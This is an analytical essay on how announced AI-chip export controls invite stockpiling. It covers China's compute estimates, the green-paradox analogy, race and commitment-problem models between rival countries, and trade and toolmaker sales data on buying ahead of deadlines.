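The example's round numbers do not describe China as a whole. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including what its companies rent through the cloud. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, or about 73,000 a month. If 2% of the stock is lost each month, that output could sustain almost 3.7 million, so China's total would grow from 2.8 million even without imports. But Huawei's 2026 output depends partly on foreign memory that it stockpiled or obtained through smugglers. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei had only Chinese-made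 HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's. At Nvidia's 2026 volume, that would be about 19,000 H100-equivalents a month, enough to sustain a stock of slightly less than a million. Under a complete ban, China's domestic output would therefore matter more in the long run than the size of any surge.

### Chips, parts and machines

An AI chip can become obsolete without losing any of its computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, fell by only about 7% between late 2023 and late 2024, but its share of the computing power of all Nvidia AI chips fell from 62% to 21% because Nvidia sold so many newer ones. Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power similarly declined, to just over 5% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

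The value of a surge depends on what it is compared with. In the worked example, the extra 200,000 chips keep the country above its own earlier level for 17 months. But the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year between 2019 and 2024. For a country whose stock grows at that rate, an extra 20% equals less than three months of growth.

A chip's age at purchase also affects how long a stockpile stays useful. Epoch AI measured how long developers kept using each chip design to train models that ranked among the ten largest at publication. For five designs from 2017 onward, the median was 3.9 years from the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. On that median, a buyer who stockpiles a two-year-old design has less than two years left to train leading models on it. Five designs are a small sample. Most of the developers could also buy newer chips whenever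 they wanted, so a company under an export control may keep using its old ones for longer.

Dies are useless without HBM, so a company needs the two in matching quantities. Each Huawei Ascend 910C uses two dies and eight stacks of the 16-gigabyte HBM that Huawei had stockpiled. A company with dies for 500,000 chips and memory for 300,000 can make only 300,000 chips, and the spare dies have no scarcity value until it finds more memory. The buying rule therefore applies to sets of parts, and the hardest part to get limits how many sets the company can complete.

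Stored parts add to the installed base only as the company assembles them, so in the stock equation they raise g for a while instead of adding to S. If parts for 200,000 chips become finished chips at a rate of 10,000 a month for 20 months, about 152,000 of those chips remain after 24 months, compared with 124,000 if all had been ready at the start, though the company has fewer chips to use early on. The calculation assumes the parts don't age in storage, which is reasonable for wear but not for obsolescence. A parts stockpile eventually runs out completely. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese buyers accumulated 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024, and in its model, Huawei uses up the last of its share in 2026.

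Chipmaking machines raise g for as long as they run. Suppose a country spends its warning period buying machines that add 5,000 chips a month. After two years, its stock is about 95,000 chips larger, less than the 124,000 that would remain if it had bought 200,000 finished chips instead. After about 29 months, the machines give it the larger stock. In the long run, they support 250,000 extra chips if their owner can still get parts and servicing, while almost none of the finished chips remain.

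Buyers can use a machine as soon as it arrives, so stockpiling is hard to distinguish from ordinary investment. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond chips together, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI treats the increase as a noisy sign of Chinese interest in stacking chips vertically, since export controls do not cover these machines. But fear of a future control would also have raised China's share.

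### The green paradox

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy. Hans-Werner Sinn (2009) argues in *The Green Paradox* that a policy expected to reduce future demand for fossil fuels can lead the owners of oil fields and mines to extract more now, which speeds up global warming. He compares such a policy to "an announced expropriation".

The effect depends on how the owner's losses change over time. Sinn (2015), in *The Green Paradox: A Supply-Side View of the Climate Problem*, calls the loss on each unit a price wedge, which is the difference between the price without the policy and the price the owner would receive under the policy if nobody changed their extraction plans. The owner discounts future wedges to present value at the return on financial assets. If this present value rises over time, the owner extracts sooner. If it stays constant, the owner's plans do not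 change, and if it falls, the owner extracts later.

For example, suppose an owner earns a 5% return and faces a wedge of $10 this year and $12 next year. The later wedge has a present value of $11.43, so the owner extracts sooner. If next year's wedge were $10.50, its present value would be $10, and the owner would have no reason to change plans. *When Do Increasing Carbon Taxes Accelerate Global Warming?*, by Edenhofer and Kalkuhl, likewise found that a rising carbon tax speeds up extraction only if it grows faster than the owners' effective discount rate.

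An export control with a long warning period meets Sinn's condition in an extreme form, because it places no burden on the buyer before the effective date and a heavy one afterwards. The seller is about to lose a market, so it has the same reason to hurry. A control that takes effect without warning gives them no chance to trade early.

The evidence for the climate version is thin, and it applies to chips less well than the logic does. Sinn notes that oil prices in April 2015 were about the same in real terms as before the price jump of May 1979, and that Germany mines lignite unusually fast for the size of its reserves. Many things affect both figures, and Sinn acknowledges that there is very little empirical research and that owners may also fear expropriation in unstable countries.

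A policy that speeds up extraction at first may still reduce the total extracted. *Is there a Green Paradox?* (2010) makes this point about a fast-rising carbon tax, and the same is true of the control in the worked example. Suppose the country would have received 20,000 chips a month without the control, just enough to keep its stock at a million. The control cuts deliveries by 10,000 chips a month, so after 20 months the country has lost as many chips as it gained in the surge. If its purchases would have grown without the control, it reaches that point sooner.

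The comparison with oil has limits because extracting oil now leaves less for later, whereas chipmakers can keep producing. A surge of chips therefore comes from idle capacity or from other customers' orders.

Sinn also doubts that governments can solve the problem by promising to tighten a policy slowly, because later governments can break the promise and owners expect them to. Chip buyers have similar reasons to be suspicious, since BIS restricted the A800 and H800 even though both complied with its earlier rules.

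### When a stockpile is a bad investment

The 200,000 chips in the example would cost $2.4 billion at $12,000 each, and the buyer cannot spend that money on newer ones. Princeton CITP reports that Nvidia's GB200 runs trained models four to five times as fast as the H100. A company that fills its data centers with old chips shortly before it can buy new ones wastes a lot of money.

Stockpiling can turn out to be a mistake if the control never comes, or if officials relax it, as BIS did for some chips in January 2026. Limited electricity makes the mistake worse, because newer chips do more work with the same power. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that an H100's value approaches zero once its electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its computing.

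Old chips hold their value better when computing is scarce. The research firm Alpine Macro argued that software written for new chips can also improve older ones, including the five-year-old A100 (Fortune, 2025). Gupta and colleagues similarly note that Tencent used efficient software to train a leading model on H20s. During 2026 the price of renting an H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January to between $2 and $3, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise*. These are open-market prices, and a control makes computing even scarcer for the buyers it targets. The objection to stockpiling is therefore strongest when the control is doubtful or likely to be short, and weakest when it lasts and the buyer has no good substitute.

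The 16-gigabyte memory stacks that Huawei stockpiled do not fit its newer Ascend 950DT, which needs 24-gigabyte ones, so Epoch AI expects Huawei to put the remaining stacks into the older 910C. This ties some of Huawei's production to an old design. But the 910C has twice the memory bandwidth of another new chip, the 950PR, which probably uses slower Chinese-made memory. The old stacks were still worth having because Huawei could not get enough modern high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for all its chips.

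A stockpile could also weaken the incentive to develop a replacement. In *Optimal management of strategic reserves of nonrenewable natural resources*, Bahel (2011) modeled a country facing embargoes of uncertain timing and length and found that its incentive to invest in a substitute grows as its reserves run down. Huawei, however, was already mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026, while it still had foreign HBM in stock.

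## How a delay changes the incentives of two rivals in a race

Governments usually impose export controls to stay ahead of a rival, so a buyer's stockpile matters to them too. Suppose two countries are developing AI. The leader makes the best chips and announces that it will stop selling them to the follower on a certain date. Nobody has any sign of the ban before the announcement, so the warning period and the legal lag are equal, and "the lag" below refers to both.

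The delay affects the race in four ways. The follower buys extra chips, which brings some of its progress forward. After sales stop, its progress slows less because it has a stockpile. It also starts work on substitutes while it can still buy foreign chips. And each government learns something about what the other wants.

### How the capability gap changes

This example uses invented figures to show how the effects combine. Suppose the follower is 12 months behind when the control is announced and would stay 12 months behind without it. During the lag before sales stop, extra chips raise the follower's pace by a tenth. Once sales stop, the stockpile keeps the follower at its normal pace for as many months as the lag lasted. After that, the control cuts its pace by a quarter, so the gap grows by 0.25 months each month.

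| Months since the announcement | Gap with no lag | Gap with a 4-month lag | Gap with a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 15.0 | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| 24 | 18.0 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| 48 | 24.0 | 21.6 | 16.8 |

After month 24, the gap grows at the same rate in all three columns, but each month of lag makes it 0.6 months smaller: 0.25 because the control starts later, 0.1 because the follower speeds up beforehand, and 0.25 because of the stockpile. So a lag would help the follower even if it never stockpiled. With a 12-month lag, the leader reaches an 18-month lead at about month 53 instead of month 24.

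A lag changes the growth rate only if the follower uses it to get something that keeps adding to its capabilities, such as chipmaking machines. Suppose these machines limit the eventual slowdown to 15% instead of 25%. By month 96 the gap between the rivals is 21.6 months, compared with 28.8 if the follower had bought only chips, and the difference between the two cases is still growing.

Substitutes complicate this, because the follower starts looking for them when it hears of the control. If they take 48 months to develop and then restore its normal pace, they arrive 48 months after it hears, regardless of the lag. By then, the control has slowed the follower for 48 months if there was no lag, but for only 24 if there was a 12-month lag and the follower built a stockpile.

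Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the October 2023 chip rules, described them as a bet that time and innovation favored the United States, even as China tried to speed up substitution. A long delay makes that bet worse. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a warning from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that Chinese companies' efforts to design around the controls could weaken them in the longer term. The same caution applies to trade restrictions in general. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) notes that the short-run and long-run effects of sanctions can differ dramatically, depending on how well the target can reallocate over time.

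A one-off shift may still have lasting effects if AI systems speed up AI research. Patell and Guest (2026) mention in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a small initial lead might compound into a much larger one. In that case, a few months gained at the right moment could alter the rest of the race. A smaller lead also leaves less room for error. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models restraint between two countries developing AI, a lead gives the leader time to respond to a secret advance by the follower, because the follower must first catch up.

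### What each side learns

The follower learns from the announcement that the leader wants to hold it back, but an announcement is weaker evidence of this than a control already in effect. Political scientists call an action a costly signal if it conveys a government's intentions through what the government gives up by taking it. Patell and Guest give the example of mobilizing troops in a crisis. An export control is costly because the leader's companies lose sales, but during the delay they lose nothing and may sell more than usual. The follower could therefore reasonably doubt that the leader will go through with the control.

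The leader can learn from the follower's chip orders how much the follower fears losing supply, but it learns less about why. A government planning to rush to build superintelligence and a cloud company worried about its customers would both order extra chips. The leader may also have to wait to see what the chips produce. The race model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals can observe a developer's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag.

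The announcement may also change what the follower wants. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, a control that Chinese leaders see as the opening of a race could help start one. With a delay, that reaction would come before the control takes effect, while the follower can still buy what it needs to race.

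### The commitment problem

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why rational governments go to war. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon gives two main reasons why governments may fail to reach one. They may hide or exaggerate their strength to get a better deal, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. This lack of trust is a commitment problem, and it can arise even if both sides know each other's strength and motives perfectly.

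Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several kinds of conflict to the same four premises. Two sides are dividing a stream of benefits over time, and

1. neither can bind itself to a future division;
2. each can use force, or some other kind of power, to lock in an expected share;
3. using power destroys some of the benefits;
4. the balance of power shifts over time.

Suppose side A is growing stronger and side B weaker. To keep B from fighting now, A must offer it at least as much as it could expect to win by fighting. A can give up everything there is to divide today, but it can only promise future concessions, and by then it will be strong enough to take them back. B therefore ignores any part of the promise that A would have reason to break. If the rest of the offer is worth less than fighting, B fights before it weakens further.

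Powell's condition for a breakdown is that the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what each side could secure by fighting. In a simple case where both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, B fights if

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the fall in B's chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that fighting would destroy. If fighting would destroy 20%, B's chance of winning must be about to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough.

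B may not fear an attack. As Fearon points out, the weakening side acts because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. His example is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia could have promised not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. Even so, German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would give way. Fear of decline made them more willing to risk war, but Fearon doubts that it alone caused the war.

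An export control puts the follower in B's position. The leader may sincerely intend to use its advantage mildly, but Patell and Guest describe two reasons for a rival to doubt a promise to do so if powerful AI is at stake. The penalty for breaking the promise may look large today but small next to the gains from dominance, and the people in government may be replaced or may change their minds once they have the power.

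### Whether an announced control causes dangerous haste

A rival's rise is usually gradual and hard to predict, but when a government announces an export control, the follower knows the date after which its position will worsen. It can then compare its options before and after that date.

Powell's condition depends on how much power shifts in each period, so a control that takes full effect on one day looks more dangerous than one that tightens in small steps. Powell explains that Fearon reached a similar result for territory that is itself a source of military strength. Two countries bargaining over such territory never fight if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, but a sudden jump can lead to war. Chips are also a source of strength, but even a complete ban on selling them changes the balance slowly, because the follower keeps the chips it already has. In the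 table, even with no lag, the gap grows by only three months a year.

The announcement can cause dangerous haste only if the follower also has something to do before the controls take effect that it could not do as well later, and would gain more than it lost by doing it. Buying chips easily meets this test. War with a nuclear power would hardly ever meet it, because war could destroy most of what the two sides are competing for.

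Powell's formula is harder to apply to sabotage. If sabotage would destroy only 5% of the benefits, the formula gives a threshold of just over five percentage points. But it assumes that using power settles the division permanently, and a damaged data center can be back in service within months. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that if one country seemed close to dominance through AI, rivals might sabotage or attack data centers before they lost the chance. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but it never did so, which weakens the precedent.

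Experts disagree widely about how likely such preventive action is. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's more recent argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligent AI. They add that governments that wrongly fear a first strike could still be quick to shoot in a crisis. These arguments concern superintelligence, but a chip control is a much smaller threat. According to Rhodium Group, China's responses to the October 2022 controls included a partial ban on products from the American memory maker Micron and restrictions on exports of gallium, germanium and graphite.

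The deadline gives the follower a reason to buy chips quickly. Because stockpiled chips work just as well after the deadline, it gives the follower no reason to rush a training run and skip safety tests. However, the grace period in the November 2026 rule does give Chinese developers who rent chips a reason to train early. If a chip control leads to careless training, it is most likely to do so where the follower rents.

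### What race models imply about a lag

Several formal models describe how much safety rivals give up to win a technology race. The three below don't include export controls or delays, so applying them to either requires inference.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

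If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. In the model, more information can also make disaster more likely. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any capability, even its own. It is 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything.

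In the model, the teams choose once and their capabilities never change, so nothing can happen during a delay. But if stockpiling reduced the lead from 0.4 to 0.3, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.6 and the chance of disaster would double to 40%. A control that took effect immediately would widen the lead and let the leader be more careful. This is a good argument for imposing controls without notice, provided the leader uses its lead to be safer.

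The team with the highest score always wins in that model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. The chance of winning depends on the difference in performance and on the race's decisiveness, m, which is how reliably better performance leads to victory. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% if m is 20. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety then greatly improves a state's odds of winning.

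Luck also changes the effect of information. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races, which in the paper's main example are those with an m above about 6.

This model also takes each state's capability as given, so neither state can buy more before a deadline. In practice, customs records and sellers' accounts could reveal a surge in purchases. The model suggests that both sides would take more risks if the surge shows that the follower has nearly caught up, and would relax if it shows that the follower is still far behind. The leader could also misread the surge. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the United States overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s and raced to catch up. When it discovered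 the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A leader that counts chip deliveries but does not know how many chips are in use could make a similar mistake.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe (2022), is the closest of the three to a race with a deadline because its model unfolds over time. Each country has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. A country can deploy the technology now or wait until it understands it better. A more capable version is more likely to win but also to cause a disaster that harms both countries. At the top level of knowledge, the technology is safe.

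Stafford and colleagues' main result is that if enmity is high and the follower's existing technology has a reasonable chance of winning, the follower gambles on it while behind and becomes more careful if it catches up. They call this follower a frustrated but capable laggard. If enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, the follower waits, and the race becomes more dangerous when the gap closes.

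The model keeps each side's chance of moving up fixed and equal, but a control would reduce the follower's chance. Suppose it is 10% a month before the control and 5% afterwards. Over six months, the follower has a 47% chance without the control and 26% with it. Waiting becomes less attractive, so a capable follower is more likely to gamble. A lag postpones this drop, but a follower that knows the date will take it into account beforehand. The lag therefore only delays the danger, unless the follower uses the time to catch up.

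Whether a delay makes the race safer depends on the follower. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a delay is harmful because it shrinks the lead, but in Stafford and colleagues' model, a smaller gap can make a hostile, capable follower more careful. Nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness for the United States and China, so the models can't be used to tell which case applies. Both models also leave out the cost of effort, which matters because a follower might cut safety research to pay for chips.

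*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, two countries may race even though each expects to lose by racing, because coming second would be even worse. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change these payoffs. The same objection applies to a delay during which nobody offers the follower anything.

### When a lag can calm a race

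A delay is more useful if the leader makes the control conditional. For example, the leader could announce that sales will stop in six months unless the follower accepts inspections of its largest data centers. The follower then has a way to avoid the cutoff, and both sides have time to negotiate.

Political scientists have argued that threatening sanctions may work better than imposing them. A target that would rather give in than endure sanctions has reason to do so before they start. Imposed sanctions therefore fall mostly on targets that have already decided to resist, so their poor record is weak evidence about how well threats work.

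Stockpiling weakens this kind of threat. Suppose the control would do 10 units of harm to the follower and the concession would do 6, so the follower prefers to concede. If each month of stockpiling reduces the harm from the control by 0.5, then after eight months the follower has nothing to gain by conceding. It also has a reason to prolong the talks until then. The leader needs a delay long enough to reach an agreement but too short for stockpiling to remove the follower's reason to concede.

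The threat works only if the follower also believes that a concession will prevent the control. The restrictions on the A800 and H800, which had complied with the earlier rules, give it reason to doubt this. Rhodium Group summed up the message to chip designers as "don't even bother", because the rules would eventually cover any new chip. A government that expects the same treatment will stockpile and concede nothing. If the leader wants to deny the chips whatever the follower does, the two have nothing to negotiate, and the delay only helps the follower prepare.

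The leader can make its promise more believable by giving up part of its advantage. Fearon notes that a rising state may avoid an attack this way, and that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact can hold without an outside enforcer, but when the rewards for leading are high, this depends on the size of the gap between the two. Continued sales of weaker chips could work similarly, since the leader can stop them if the follower breaks the agreement. Such an arrangement may not have to last forever, because, as Patell and Guest observe, a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

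The leader can also limit stockpiling while it negotiates, because it controls the supply. It could hold monthly sales at their earlier level from the day of the announcement and ban them if the talks fail. The follower could still work on substitutes during the talks, but it would have few extra chips to use if it refused to concede.

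## What trade and sales figures show about buying before deadlines

China imported nearly $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, about 70% more than in the same months of 2022. Buyers were probably stockpiling, since Japan's controls on such equipment took effect on July 23 and the Dutch controls on September 1. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission's research service, cites the Financial Times's report of the surge and lists three likely causes: fear of these controls, the limits on American equipment, and the American rules that cover some foreign-made equipment.

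Customs records show what crossed the border and what it cost, but not why the buyer wanted it. A factory manager who expects a ban and one who is opening a new production line may order the same machine in the same month.

### How economists measure early buying

When buyers stockpile before an export control, their imports should rise above normal between the first sign of the control and its effective date, then fall below normal because they already have what they need. If imports stay high after that date, growing demand is a more likely explanation, unless buyers expect another control.

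Stockpiling is hard to measure because it requires estimating what imports would have been without the coming controls. Suppose China's imports of a machine that will soon be controlled rise by 70%, while its imports of similar machines that nobody plans to control rise by 30%. General growth in China's chip industry could explain the 30%, and dividing 1.70 by 1.30 leaves an increase of 31%. Suppose also that other countries' imports of the first machine fall by 10% and their imports of the uncontrolled machines stay level. Dividing 1.31 by 0.90 gives what economists call a triple-difference estimate, an increase of about 45% that neither China's growth nor the world market explains.

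Both comparisons can give a wrong estimate. Chinese factories may also stockpile the uncontrolled machine in case officials restrict it next, which makes the estimate too low. If the manufacturer has no spare capacity and sends China machines it would otherwise have sold to Taiwan, the calculation counts those machines twice, once as a rise in China and once as a fall elsewhere. A country that buys a similar mix of machines on China's scale and has no reason to expect controls would be a better comparison, but no such country exists.

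In *Understanding China's 2024–25 Frontloading from the Lens of Product-Level Export Baskets*, Lu and Milkov (2026) studied Chinese exporters who rushed goods to the United States before tariff increases. They described normal trade by finding groups of products whose exports tend to move together across months and destinations, rather than relying on a single comparison. Researchers could try the same approach on chipmaking equipment, although there are few types of machine and a few large orders can change a month's total.

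Early buying also distorts estimates of what a control achieves. Suppose a country normally imports 100 machines a month, and its factories buy 20 of them a month early, just before a control takes effect. Imports then fall 33%, from 120 to 80, even though the factories received every machine they wanted.

### What customs figures hide

Customs codes are broader than export controls. Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, treated all products under certain six-digit codes as controlled, although only some of them required a license. He notes that this biases the estimated effects toward zero. Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues built their own table to match controlled products to the more detailed ten-digit codes in US export statistics. But even a ten-digit code may cover both a scanner that needs a license and one that doesn't.

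Import values also reflect both prices and quantities. Kim and Cho (2024), in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, found that South Korea's chip exports fell after October 2022, but so did the price per unit, especially for memory. Because prices fell during a worldwide slump, the fall in export value overstates the drop in the number of chips Korean companies shipped. A factory that switches from new equipment models to older ones may also buy more machines for the same money.

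Import figures by country of origin can also understate how much China buys from American companies, because those companies make some of their equipment abroad. ThreatCluster's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Imports Surge Amid U.S. Export Controls* reports that in 2025 China's equipment imports directly from the United States fell by more than 34% to $2 billion, while imports from Singapore rose 17% to $5.7 billion and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. An analyst quoted in *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia* attributed the increase mainly to American equipment makers that had expanded production in Southeast Asia.

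Delivery times are the biggest obstacle to detecting stockpiling in trade figures. Buyers react to news by placing orders, but customs officers record a machine only when it arrives. Buyers had 217 days' warning of the Dutch controls. If a scanner took a year to arrive, a factory that received it in August 2023 had ordered it before the first public sign of those controls, perhaps because of the American rules or for ordinary reasons.

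### The surge in equipment imports

China's equipment imports fell before they surged. *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, from the South Korean research institute KIEP, found a 32.5% decline after the American rules of October 2022. The decline was steepest in regions with advanced factories and foreign owners such as Samsung and SK Hynix. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Tech Sanctions Against China Are Starting to Bite Hard* reported a 23% year-on-year drop in customs data.

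Hayakawa writes that Dutch equipment exports to China had shown no clear trend before 2023 but "skyrocketed" from May 2023. The timing fits early buying well, since the rise began four months after news reports of the agreement with Washington and four months before the Dutch rule took effect.

In October 2023 China imported $4.3 billion worth of chipmaking equipment, up nearly 80% from $2.4 billion a year earlier, according to Display Daily's *China Sees Jump in Semiconductor Equipment Imports Amid Latest US Export Controls*. That total includes machines for making flat-panel displays. The October 2022 figure was probably low, because American equipment controls took effect that month.

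The month between the announcement of the new American rules and their taking effect can explain little of the October surge, which the South China Morning Post attributed to stockpiling before the rules. BIS released them on October 17, and a factory could hardly order a complex machine and receive it within two weeks. Chinese companies may have ordered early because of press reports that began in June. They may also have hurried to take delivery of Dutch machines, since ASML could ship some newly controlled scanners only until the end of the year. Bonnet and colleagues found that China's equipment imports in December 2023 were nearly double those of a year earlier, which supports the second explanation.

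However, imports stayed high through the first half of 2024 and eased later in the year. A rush to beat the Dutch deadline should have ended in January. Either Chinese factories had started to prepare for the next round of controls, or they needed many of the machines anyway.

China's chip imports fell 13.2% in the first ten months of 2022 (Cao, 2022, *China's chip imports see biggest drop in 2022*). Bonnet and colleagues show that they fell further in 2023 and recovered only modestly in early 2024, while equipment imports were surging. AI chips are a small part of the chip trade, so these totals are a poor measure of AI chip imports. The totals also depend on China's role as a manufacturer. Chen (2026) points out that China's chip imports and exports have risen roughly in tandem over ten years, while its chip output almost quadrupled. An increase in national chip imports is therefore poor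 evidence of stockpiling, and the evidence for AI chips has to come from individual companies.

### The toolmakers' own records

Sales records avoid some of these problems because a seller knows which model it sold and who bought it. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, uses such records. The committee, which investigates competition with China's ruling party, asked five equipment makers for data on their 2022 to 2024 fiscal years and part of 2025. The five are Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Together they have 80% to 85% of the world market.

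Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five companies' products and services in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, and China's share of their revenue reached 39%. The committee's figures imply that sales to the rest of the world fell by about 13% over the same two years, so the companies had spare capacity to serve China.

The records are most revealing for ASML. The table shows what share of the machines it sold went to China, by number of machines. Dry scanners print without the layer of water that immersion scanners use, and they mostly make older kinds of chips.

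| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry scanners | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All ASML scanners | 29% | 44% | 59% |

China accounted for only 36% of ASML's revenue in 2024, because the company's most expensive machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, go to other countries. ASML's chief executive expected China to provide a bit over 25% of system sales in 2025, and China's share of revenue that year was about 29%.

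Dry scanners offer a rough comparison, because controls and rumors of controls mostly concerned immersion scanners. China's share of immersion scanners rose by 44 percentage points in two years, and its share of dry scanners by 28. Much of the increase therefore looks like a general expansion of China's chip industry, with additional buying of the machines that controls threatened. The comparison is imperfect because a factory with immersion scanners also needs dry ones, and a cautious buyer might have stockpiled both.

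Chinese factories nearly tripled their orders for ASML's NXT:1980i, an older immersion scanner, between 2023 and 2024, while Dutch controls cut their orders for two newer models to zero. Some buyers probably chose the older model because they could no longer get the newer ones. Others may have bought it because they expected the Dutch government to restrict it next, which it did in September 2024.

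The committee also examined sales to companies that the US government restricted later. For four of the five toolmakers, 45% of revenue from China in 2022 to 2024 came from companies that were on an American restricted list by February 2025, although many were not on one when they bought the machines. Lam's sales to this group rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $3.7 billion in 2024, while its sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million. The committee suggests that new companies, some linked to Huawei, were stepping in for the restricted ones.

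Large purchases may have led officials to list these companies, so the data don't establish that the companies bought quickly because they expected to be listed. The committee looked back from a list that officials had already drawn up, and a company that buys billions of dollars' worth of machines is likely to attract officials' attention. The list would contain many recent big buyers even if none of them had bought early. The data do show that a control on named companies leaves others free to keep buying until officials identify them.

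The committee wants much stricter controls, and outsiders can't check the confidential documents behind its figures. It also contradicts itself about the American toolmakers' sales to already restricted companies, reporting in the main text that they fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024 but in a footnote that they grew by 16%. The totals for China are more reliable because they don't depend on how the committee classified each buyer.

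### Studies of the chip controls

Bonnet and colleagues studied four rounds of American controls by applying the triple-difference method to monthly exports from January 2017 to August 2024. The data covered 32 product types from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies. American chip exports to China fell by about 21%. Exports of controlled equipment types from the other economies rose by 66%, or roughly $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the European Union, 94% for Singapore and 65% for Japan, while Taiwan's equipment exports fell by 38%.

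These estimates include every reason Chinese factories bought more of the equipment than the comparison predicts, and Bonnet and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of each. When they allowed for changes in each country's demand for broader groups of related products, the estimated increase in equipment exports fell from 66% to about 37%. China's factory-building therefore seems to explain much of the 66%.

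The timing also has more than one possible explanation. The increase becomes clear about eight months after a control takes effect. For the October 2022 controls, that was June 2023, when Chinese factories were trying to buy before the Japanese and Dutch deadlines, but eight months is also a plausible delivery time for machines ordered to replace American ones. The increase was larger after the controls of late 2023 (74%) than after those of October 2022 (28%). The main Japanese and Dutch rules were in force by late 2023, so buyers who were still stockpiling must mostly have feared later rules.

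Hayakawa reached a different result with data from January 2018 to September 2023. He estimated that the American rules of October 2022 reduced Dutch equipment exports to China and had no significant effect on Japan's. His data include the start of the Dutch surge but end before the large imports of late 2023 and early 2024, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Do threatened sanctions raise trade?

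Afesorgbor (2019), in *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade*, studied how sanctions affected trade between 1960 and 2009. He used a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries trade from the size of their economies and the distance between them. He found that imposed sanctions reduced trade but threats of sanctions increased it. He suggested that companies on both sides might be stockpiling, but he did not measure their stocks.

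In contrast to earlier work, *Timing the Impact of Sanctions on Trade* (Dai, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2021) used a newer database and found that trade was already falling before sanctions officially began. Estimates also depend heavily on the statistical method. *From Imposition to Lifting* (2026) estimates that sanctions cut trade between the two sides by 58%, and its preferred estimates are 50% larger than those from the traditional method.

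The most detailed evidence comes from Russia. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) combines Russian customs records with the dates on which nine governments sanctioned particular products. Most sanctions came in March and April 2022, too suddenly for companies to react beforehand. Later ones were easier to predict because governments often copied each other's lists. If companies stockpile when they see a sanction coming, Russian imports of the products sanctioned later should have risen before those sanctions began.

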